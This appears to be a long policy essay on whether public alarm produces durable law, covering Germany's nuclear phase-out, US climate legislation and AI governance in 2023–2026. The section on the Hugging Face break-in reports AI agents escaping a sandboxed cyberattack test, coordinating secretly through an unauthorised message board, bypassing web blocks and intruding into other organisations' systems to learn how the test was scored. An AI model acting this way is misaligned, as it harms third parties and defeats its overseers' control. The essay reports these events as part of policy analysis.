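Jarvis and colleagues accept that closing reactors also prevents accidents, but conclude that policymakers would have to "significantly overestimate" the risk or the cost of an accident for the exit to be worthwhile. At €200 billion per accident, somewhat more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, closing the reactors would by a rough calculation pay for itself only if they would otherwise have had an accident every 25 to 70 years. The whole world, with more than 400 reactors, has had two accidents of that size since the 1950s. If an accident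 in crowded western Germany would cost €1 trillion, the break-even rate falls to one every 125 to 330 years, which still looks too high for about ten reactors, but not absurdly so.

Closing a reactor also stops it from producing more waste, and nobody knows exactly what it will cost to store waste for thousands of years. The 2020 version cites estimates of the combined benefits of avoiding accidents and waste, and even the largest is far below the estimated cost of $12 billion a year. The published version's cost estimate is lower, but it still exceeds those benefits.

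Supporters of the exit often say that it helped renewable energy grow, because investors knew the reactors would not compete with it. Deschenes says that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after allowing for faster investment in renewables. Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at Berkeley, had a different objection. He told Grist that everyone already knew coal does more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question is how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. This is reasonable, but it concerns the next few decades, and people died from coal smoke in the past decade. Germany set a final deadline of 2038 for coal, 16 years after the one for nuclear power, and phasing out coal first would have avoided most of the harm.

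Deciding which law to blame for the deaths is harder. The economists compare the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors running after 2011, which assumes that Merkel's extension would have lasted. But a Social Democratic and Green government could have won an election and restored the 2002 law, which would have closed most of the same reactors over the following decade anyway. Some of the deaths are therefore attributable to the patient, organised politics behind the 2002 law as well as to the alarm of 2011.

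### Why the German law lasted

Germany has kept to its nuclear exit since 2011 through several changes of government and an energy crisis. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, a coalition that included the Greens let the last three reactors run a few months longer, until 15 April 2023, but refused to order fresh fuel. Public opinion had moved by then. In a 2015 survey 81 per cent of Germans supported the exit, whereas Dei and colleagues cite polls from 2024 and 2025 in which majorities wanted nuclear power back. In June 2026 former plant managers wrote to the government that restarting reactors was technically feasible, according to *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) in World Nuclear News, an industry outlet. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported another appeal by experts in November.

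None of this has reopened a reactor. Operators have been dismantling the plants, so a restart becomes slower and more expensive each year, whatever parliament decides. The Swiss ban is easier to reverse because it applies only to new reactors. Parliament voted to lift it in June 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*, 2026). By October, an alliance of left-wing and centrist parties had submitted more than 131,800 signatures to challenge that decision (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). The law requires only 50,000, so the ban now depends on whether its organised supporters can win a vote.

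Patashnik's idea of policy feedback suggests another reason the German law lasted so long. The law gave the renewables industry a larger market, while the people it harmed didn't know it had harmed them. Doctors can't trace a death from heart disease to a particular coal plant, let alone to the closure of a reactor 300 kilometres away, so nobody organised the victims. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) makes a similar point about road accidents, which kill more than 3,000 people a year in France but cause less emotion than much rarer plane and train crashes.

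Alarm and organisation achieved a lot together in Germany, which should both encourage and worry people who want to combine them on AI. Leicht fears that an angry public will produce imprecise laws. The German law was precise, with a closing date for each reactor, and it did what its supporters wanted. The harm came from the energy sources that replaced nuclear power. An AI law could do similar harm if, for example, it stopped careful companies from offering powerful models and their customers switched to less careful companies abroad.

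Economists could judge Germany's exit from nuclear power because reactors had run for decades with only a few severe accidents, whereas frontier AI has no comparable record.

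## United States climate law from 2009 to 2026

American climate law has been much less durable than Germany's nuclear exit, which has survived several changes of government. A bill to limit carbon emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate a year later. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy instead, and in 2025 a new Congress repealed many of them. Newman took the climate movement as his model for patient work on AI, so it matters why its laws have been so fragile.

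### The cap-and-trade bill

The 2009 bill would have set a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions and lowered it over time. Companies would have needed tradable permits to emit, so that cuts would be made where they were cheapest. Congress had used the same method against acid rain in 1990, and it worked and cost less than expected.

On 26 June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. *Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), traces the bill to negotiations between more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of several large environmental groups. Their coalition, the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, had published a detailed plan that January, days before Barack Obama became president. In July 2010 the Senate Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on finding the 60 votes it needed.

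Skocpol argues that the bill failed because insiders negotiated it without an organised base in the states. She compares it with the Affordable Care Act, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. Supporters of that law had built a network, Health Care for America Now, which spent $47 million over two years linking unions and community groups across the country. In January 2010 a Republican won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which nearly stopped the health bill. Local groups then pressed House Democrats to pass it.

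The climate campaign was well funded. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year, and another group spent about $50 million on advertising and sent some 200 organisers to 28 states. But the advertisements promoted action in general and included little about the bill. In May 2009 only 24 per cent of Americans told the pollster Rasmussen that they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents told families that it would cost them up to $3,100 a year. If either side alarmed the public in the summer of 2009, it was the bill's opponents, who warned about energy bills.

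The companies in the partnership could also hedge by helping to write the plan while belonging to trade associations that were likely to lobby against it. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making concessions.

In April 2010 an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The attention it drew might have helped the bill, but senators had been trying to win votes from oil states with concessions, which now became harder to offer. Environmentalists further to the left thought the spill could have started a mass movement. Skocpol finds this implausible, because nobody had spent the previous months organising such a movement or agreeing on its demands.

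### Other reasons the bill failed

The recession probably made the climate bill harder to pass, but it can't fully explain why it failed. *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (Legal Planet, 2013) draws on earlier research by its author, an economist. He and a colleague had found that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment rose. He had also found that conservative representatives from poor districts with high emissions did not vote for carbon limits. Skocpol replies that the health law passed during the same recession, and that the climate bill itself passed the House.

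Most bills in the Senate need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. The health bill got exactly 60 in December 2009, all from Democrats and their independent allies. A climate bill couldn't reach 60 that way because some Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose it. Democrats finished the health law through budget reconciliation, a procedure for taxes and spending that needs only a simple majority. But the Senate had voted in April 2009 against using reconciliation for cap and trade.

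Six Republican senators voted for a carbon cap in 2003, but by 2010 none would support one. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) notes that Republican voters' views shifted while Fox News was attacking climate science, though the timing doesn't prove that Fox caused the shift. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* treats the radicalisation of the conservative movement as the root cause of cap-and-trade's failure. Skocpol largely agrees, and criticises environmentalists for not noticing that radicalisation.

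Her comparison with health care therefore supports organising less than it first appears to. Health Care for America Now mainly had to keep Democrats' support. A similar climate network would have had to win over Democrats from coal states, or Republicans who feared a challenge from the right of their own party. Her evidence that the insider strategy failed is strong, but it is much less clear that a better-organised campaign would have won in 2010.

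### Subsidies in place of a cap

The next large attempt, the Inflation Reduction Act, offered tax credits to people and companies that built or bought clean energy technology, and avoided raising the price of fossil fuels. *Same old story with a different ending*, a study of climate policy elites, describes the law as a compromise that rewarded clean energy without punishing fossil fuel interests. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* explains that the law's supporters meant to fix the political failings of the 2009 approach. Congress gave the law final approval on 12 August 2022 (Fram 2022, *House approves Inflation Reduction Act*). Democrats passed it through reconciliation with no Republican votes.

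The law's designers were counting on policy feedback, expecting that if a factory opened in a Republican district, its workers, its owners and their representative would want to keep the credits. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, 85 per cent of the investment and 68 per cent of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts by design.

Some researchers expected the plan to work. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, January 2025) listed 32 House Republicans who might vote against a large-scale repeal. The list was based on investment in each district, how competitive the seat was, and the member's environmental record. Fourteen had signed a letter in August 2024 asking their leaders to keep the credits. The Republican majority was so small that a few of them could have blocked a bill.

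### How members voted

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed another letter defending the credits. Reuters reporter Valerie Volcovici noted that they presented the credits as part of President Trump's own "energy dominance" agenda. In May, 14 of them repeated their support. The following week, as Inside Climate News reported in *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending changes that ended or phased out most of the credits. Thirteen of the 14 voted yes, and the other missed the vote but had intended to vote yes. Buddy Carter of Georgia, who had signed the August 2024 letter, also voted yes, although his district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs linked to the IRA.

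The Senate passed its version by 51 to 50, and the House approved it on 3 July. The Clerk of the House recorded 218 votes to 214, with nobody absent. Two more Republican votes against the bill would have defeated it. According to The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025), all 21 signers of the March letter voted yes.

Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania were the only House Republicans to vote against the bill (Hutzler and Peller, 2025, *The 2 House Republicans who voted no*). Mihan and Fankhauser had put Fitzpatrick on their list because of his environmental record, and had found no clean energy investment in his district. All the members for the 25 Republican districts with the most investment voted for the bill, and only two of them had signed the August 2024 letter.

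Members of Congress were not voting on the credits alone, so Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* goes a little too far in calling the result "the nail in the coffin" for the theory that green investment creates Republican defenders. Don Bacon of Nebraska, who signed the March letter, told The New Republic that he had to weigh the whole bill and that making the tax cuts permanent mattered more. Something similar happened to the Affordable Care Act in 2017. A direct attempt to repeal it failed by one Senate vote, but a few months later Congress used a tax bill to abolish its penalty for going without insurance.

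The defenders also won some concessions. In June a dozen House Republicans (2025) wrote to the Senate that they were proud to have prevented a full repeal, and asked that deadlines depend on when construction started and that companies remain able to sell their credits. The final law let companies keep selling credits and exempted wind and solar projects from the new deadline if construction began within a year. Investment in their districts may have given members a reason to soften the repeal, but not to vote against their party.

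### Why so few people defended the law

Voters seem to have put very little pressure on these members. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new clean energy projects. They compared people within the same state because states differ in many other ways. People in the nearest fifth were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than those in the farthest fifth to say they had noticed a project. Those in the nearest fifth were no more likely to hold President Biden responsible for clean energy investment, although the survey could have missed an effect of a few points.

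Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects and found that governors got more credit than Biden. Governors commented on the projects more often than the White House did. Republican governors commented on 59 per cent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies mostly thanked governors and local officials.

Two studies found no sign that the investments won votes. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared 2024 election results in similar counties with and without new investment and found no consistent reward or punishment. Earlier studies had found that voters punish governments for major climate reforms, so the lack of consistent punishment was an improvement.

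Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd also found no gain for Democrats. Their paper for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, looks closely at two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky, that were supposed to create 1,700 and 5,000 jobs. People there valued the jobs but thought state money mattered more than federal money, and they assumed the plants were safe whatever Congress did. Most of the workers had not been hired yet, so they could not organise. Opponents of the Michigan plant already lived nearby, and in August 2024 they voted out three township board members who had supported it. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

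*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) found some evidence on the other side. In counties that qualified for extra credits because of their history with fossil fuels, support for minimum renewable energy requirements rose by 5 percentage points compared with other counties, but support for limits on carbon emissions did not change significantly.

Factories take years to build, and Congress repealed the credits after less than three, so supporters could say the law needed more time. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing it a year earlier would have helped. The Kentucky plant was announced in 2021, before the law existed, and people still didn't connect it with federal policy. With more time, more workers would have had jobs to lose, but they would still have had to learn that those jobs depended on the law.

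### Which provisions lasted

The law treated technologies very differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) reports that nuclear and geothermal power kept many of their incentives. According to Clean Air Task Force's *Taking Stock of Energy and Climate Policy Since 2020*, Congress also took back grant money that agencies had not yet committed.

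| What the 2022 law supported | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Wind and solar power | Credits end for projects not running by the end of 2027, unless construction began by 4 July 2026 |
| Electric cars and home solar panels | Credits ended in 2025 |
| Energy-efficient buildings | Credits for new homes and commercial buildings ended in mid-2026 |
| Grants | Congress cancelled the uncommitted money |
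| Factories making batteries and other components | Most credits continue, with limits on Chinese involvement |
| Nuclear and geothermal power | Many incentives continue |
| Biofuels | Credits continue |

The technologies that did best already had Republican support. Clean Air Task Force says that policy for "clean firm" electricity, meaning low-carbon power available in any weather, has been especially resilient, and points to a series of bipartisan energy laws since 2020. Biofuels have long had political support in farm states. Gazmararian and colleagues suggest that feedback is more likely to work through organised interest groups than through voters, and these exceptions fit that view. But wind and solar companies also had lobbyists, and they lost most of their policy support. Allies in the governing party seem to have mattered more than how much an industry had invested.

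*How the Inflation Reduction Act Died in the U.S. Congress* cites the Princeton researcher Jesse Jenkins, who estimated that the original law would have cut American emissions by more than 40 per cent between 2005 and 2035. After the repeal he expected a cut of about 25 per cent.

### The endangerment finding

When cap and trade failed, Obama's government could still regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the act covered them, and in December 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that they endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding required the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles, and it supported later rules for power plants. The finding survived a court challenge and Trump's first term.

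In Donald Trump's second term, the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026 and abolished greenhouse gas standards for new vehicles, with effect from 20 April (Jones 2026, *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). Rules on other pollutants from vehicles stayed in place. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion of harm through extra air pollution, on top of the damage to the climate.

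States, cities and environmental groups have sued over the repeal. Francis Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) dates the first case to 18 February. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments. In July about 20 states and their allies asked it to pause the case for 30 days, saying the EPA had put new, undisclosed analysis into the final rule. By mid-August the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers are stalling until 2029, when a Democrat might take office.

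Whatever their motive, they have good reason to worry about the ruling. The EPA argues that the Clean Air Act doesn't let it regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. If the Supreme Court agreed, a future president could not restore the finding without a new law from Congress. In September, Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* reported further repeals and said it was unclear whether the courts would accept a complete retreat.

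### Does a statute outlast alarm?

Americans were still worried about the climate at the time of the 2025 repeal. An opinion piece in The New Republic cites Yale survey data for eight of the districts whose members signed the March letter. In each, at least 58 per cent of people were worried about global warming and at least 60 per cent supported a move to clean energy. Those members could still vote for the repeal because few voters treated the issue as a priority. A change of government and an organised opposition brought down the Inflation Reduction Act, and lasting but mild public concern did little to protect it.

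The Inflation Reduction Act's form made it easier to repeal. Democrats had passed it by a simple majority through reconciliation, and Republicans used the same procedure to undo it. The Clean Air Act, which passed with support from both parties, is still in force after 56 years, and repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. Downs was right that the agencies people create when they are enthusiastic tend to persist. The EPA, for example, has existed since 1970, but a hostile president could still use the agency to withdraw its own rules.

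A federal law requiring AI companies to test their models would be much more like the Clean Air Act than a tax credit. It could not easily pass through reconciliation, so it would probably need votes from both parties. It would then be hard to repeal, although the president would still choose who enforced it.

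## AI warnings and government action in 2023 and 2026

Congress passed no law on catastrophic AI risk after either of the two main waves of alarm, in the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2026. Presidents instead used orders and agreements that needed no vote. In 2023 people feared what AI might do later, but by the summer of 2026 AI agents had already broken into other organisations' computers.

### A letter and a sentence

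The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, that March. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

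On 30 May another charity, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They gave up little by signing, because the statement contained no specific demands.

Governments reacted quickly. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the same three executives in late May, and on 7 June he announced an international summit on AI safety. In July the White House obtained its voluntary commitments from seven companies. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

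### The order and the summit

President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI.

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and most of them have little to do with extinction. A summary under the same title in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists competition, privacy, discrimination and jobs among its subjects. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" a year earlier, so officials had proposals ready on several of these subjects when the alarm came, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

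The order's main requirement for companies was to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. No model publicly known at the time had used that many operations. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) calls the order "a light-touch approach" that relied heavily on voluntary commitments. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

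Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, ministers and executives met at Bletchley Park in England. The Bletchley Declaration created no obligations, but the meeting began a series of summits whose focus soon moved away from safety. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but in Paris in February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration.

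The other was a regular scientific assessment, led by Bengio. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It makes no policy recommendations. Even so, the United States declined to back it, though China did, as Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* complained.

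### Why the institutes outlived the order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo anything that hindered the new policy.

The American AI Safety Institute survived this review. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security and helping industry. The British institute had grown out of a taskforce that Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

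Part of the explanation is legal. The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a much older body that Congress funds. Biden's order gave NIST work to do, but the institute did not depend on the order to exist, so it stayed open when the order was revoked. Closing it would have taken a separate decision, and by then it employed staff and had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

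The new government could also use people who knew how to test AI models. Officials who cared little about losing control of AI still wanted to know whether a model could help hackers, or how good the best Chinese models were. A president who disliked regulation had no such other use for an order that required companies to hand over test results.

A less flattering reason is that neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model, and companies tested with them by agreement. Companies had more reason to object to the reporting duty, which was compulsory. In terms of policy feedback, the institutes had gained a few defenders and provoked little opposition.

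The American institute's survival is better evidence of durability than the British institute's. Britain changed government in July 2024, but the incoming Labour party had promised stricter AI rules than its predecessor, so the British institute never faced a government that wanted to abolish it. The American institute faced a more hostile government and lost its first director, its name and much of its original purpose, but it kept the ability to test models, which would have taken time to rebuild.

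### ControlAI in Westminster

Sunak's summit led to a British institute but no law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer terms. ControlAI, based in London, has tried to hold the government to the manifesto promise.

ControlAI's staff email members of parliament and peers, often without an introduction, to ask for a meeting. There they explain that leading scientists and the chief executives of AI companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction. They then ask the politician to support a short public statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and that the government should introduce the binding regulation it promised. ControlAI also gives members of the public an online tool for writing to their representatives.

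Between late 2024 and May 2025 one employee briefed more than 70 politicians from Westminster and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most knew little about AI. By December 2025 more than 100 politicians had publicly backed the campaign, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister.

This is some of the best evidence for Soares's claim that politicians can cope with hearing about extinction directly. The evidence is incomplete because the politicians who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the email, and nobody sent a softer message to a comparable group. The campaign does show that patient lobbying can include an alarming message.

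The campaign had not produced a law by the beginning of 2026, and the government had still not published a bill. Ministers had put the bill off a year earlier, reportedly because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. Even if all the campaign's supporters had sat at Westminster, they would have made up about 7 per cent of the nearly 1,500 members of the House of Commons and House of Lords. Most were backbenchers or peers, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Signing a statement also carries little political risk, as was true of voting for the nuclear freeze in 1983.

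### Trump changes course, partly

In the United States the second wave began among officials. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, and the administration had to consider what would happen if hackers got a similar model. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the commentator Mowshowitz describes officials being dragged "kicking and screaming" into supervising the release of frontier models, and says the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who should be in charge.

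Trump signed an AI order on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, in May, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he had concerns about a similar policy, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens with praise for the industry and the statement that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

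The order created a voluntary arrangement in which the government can examine frontier models before release. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, first tests a model against a secret benchmark to decide whether it counts as frontier AI. A company can also ask whether a model it is still developing is likely to qualify.

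On 4 August the leading companies went to Washington to review a draft of the framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. A month later, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

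### The break-in at Hugging Face

By August there was also public alarm. In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated for OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

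OpenAI disclosed in August that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other people's systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

The attack was what Kingdon calls a focusing event, one that draws attention to a problem. It harmed few people directly, but it confirmed a fear many people already had, that an AI could escape from a test. Voluntary testing before release would have come too late to prevent it, so MacCarthy and Beier want oversight of the research itself.

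In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity, through international coordination, to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. According to the think tank IFP, their letter makes three claims: that companies are close to automating this research fully, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to slow it down is a good response. The letter asked for the means to slow down later, whereas the 2023 letter called for an immediate stop.

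### Which companies wanted to slow down

In September the leaders of two frontier companies said publicly that development should go more slowly. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) compares their positions.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had the most detailed plan. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The American government would help those companies coordinate, first with other democracies and eventually with authoritarian states. Amodei admitted that getting China to cooperate would be hard.

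OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessment and incident reporting, and for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Sam Altman expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be. He stressed that pacing development did not mean stopping it, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

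Nvidia and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, and both had commercial reasons. A slower industry would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips. Meta was trying to catch up with the companies proposing the slowdown, and could reasonably suspect that they wanted to preserve their lead. Anthropic and OpenAI also had interests at stake, because both had just admitted to embarrassing incidents and a shared slowdown would hurt them less than slowing down alone.

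The debate led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise evaluators access without government action. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access and could not veto their reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November, though it can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements go well beyond anything the laboratories agreed to in 2023, but no law requires them, so the companies can end them.

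### What the White House did in September

Trump briefly seemed ready to take tougher action. On 22 September he said of AI, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." A week later he had lunch with technology executives at the White House, signed an executive order, and published an accord with six companies.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the legal definition stays the same for now. Trump had polled his social media followers, who preferred the name to "superior intelligence". His science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’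 means for the Pentagon* that the federal government was using the term by mid-November, although some experts considered it more aspirational than accurate.

The change could cause problems for campaigners such as Yudkowsky who want to ban superintelligence, because official American usage now applies almost the same word even to spam filters.

The accord deals with safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

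1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to Deutscher, the companies already followed several of its practices. Five of the six had also made voluntary commitments to Biden's White House in 2023, including safety testing by outside experts.

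None of the four layers requires anybody to slow down, which is probably why Meta and Nvidia could sign. Amodei also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### What is binding, and on whom

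Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

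| Measure in 2026 | Whom it binds | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of 2 June | Federal agencies | Improve cyber defences and set up a voluntary review of frontier models |
| Review framework, August | Nobody; companies choose whether to take part | Unpublished |
| Order of 29 September | Federal agencies | Use the term "super intelligence" and draft a definition for Congress |
| Accord of 29 September | Nobody in law; six companies signed | Four layers of safety controls |
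| Charter of the Force, 15 October | The Force itself | Settle the government's approach to AI within 120 days |

None of these measures puts a legal duty on AI companies, unlike Biden's order, which made a few companies report their tests. The companies' new legal duties in the United States come from state laws. The best-known attempt to hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face attack is a lawsuit by California.

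The accord might still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving customers, and it has often used this power against firms that broke public promises about privacy or security. Ferguson could try the same with a company that signed the accord and then ignored it. But he doesn't have to, and deception would be harder to prove than if the company had broken a definite promise, because the accord mostly describes what companies should do.

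### The Force by December

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael took on building a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. Clayton and the national cyber director would run a working group on the accord. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

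The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not say what would happen to a company that reported late.

By early December, the Force's known output was still mostly what it had agreed at that meeting. *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026), an opinion piece listed by RealClearPolitics, was still describing what the Force had "a chance to do". The 120 days run until 12 February 2027, so it would be unfair to call this a failure.

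In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, a former chief AI officer of the NSA expects Clayton to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. Clayton knows this model because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such a body for stockbrokers. The former NSA official warns that nobody will trust the six companies if they both define safety and judge whether they have achieved it. He wants public-interest groups and other outsiders to advise on the standards.

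The comparison with stockbrokers leaves out that federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join their self-regulatory body. A broker the body expels loses the right to trade. But an AI company that disliked its fellow members' rules could leave, unless Congress passed a law to prevent it.

### Did the alarm buy anything lasting?

The record fits the complaint that alarm produces quick executive action that is easy to reverse. Biden's order came seven months after the pause letter and lasted less than 15 months. Trump's accord came less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, and a company could drop it at any time with some damage to its reputation. In both years the affected companies were better placed than anybody else to shape the response because they took part in the discussions.

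The 2026 accord may have replaced something stronger. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes the encouragement for companies to write their own standards as a concession by Trump, who had been talking about the Justice Department a week earlier. If Meyer is right about why protest fades, a signing ceremony with six famous executives could also calm people without changing much. However, legislators can quote the accord's statement that its measures might one day become law.

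Defenders of alarm can answer that the executive actions left institutions behind. Without the fear of 2023, Sunak probably would not have spent £100 million on a team to test AI models. When Mythos arrived three years later, the British government had specialists who could examine it, and Mowshowitz notes that their work revealed a substantial gap between an early version and a later one. A government that started hiring in April 2026 could not have done that. Downs would have expected the institute to last.

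The American case supports the defence less well. The renamed institute survived, and the expertise built in response to alarm was available, but the White House chose the NSA to decide which models count as frontier AI.

The claim that alarm slowed AI development is much weaker. No frontier company stopped for six months in 2023, and three years later companies were building agents that could break into Hugging Face. Alarm may have given governments more time to prepare, since they began studying the problem before a serious incident forced them to. The September 2026 proposals for pacing AI development would be a better test, but by December neither Congress nor the White House had adopted one.

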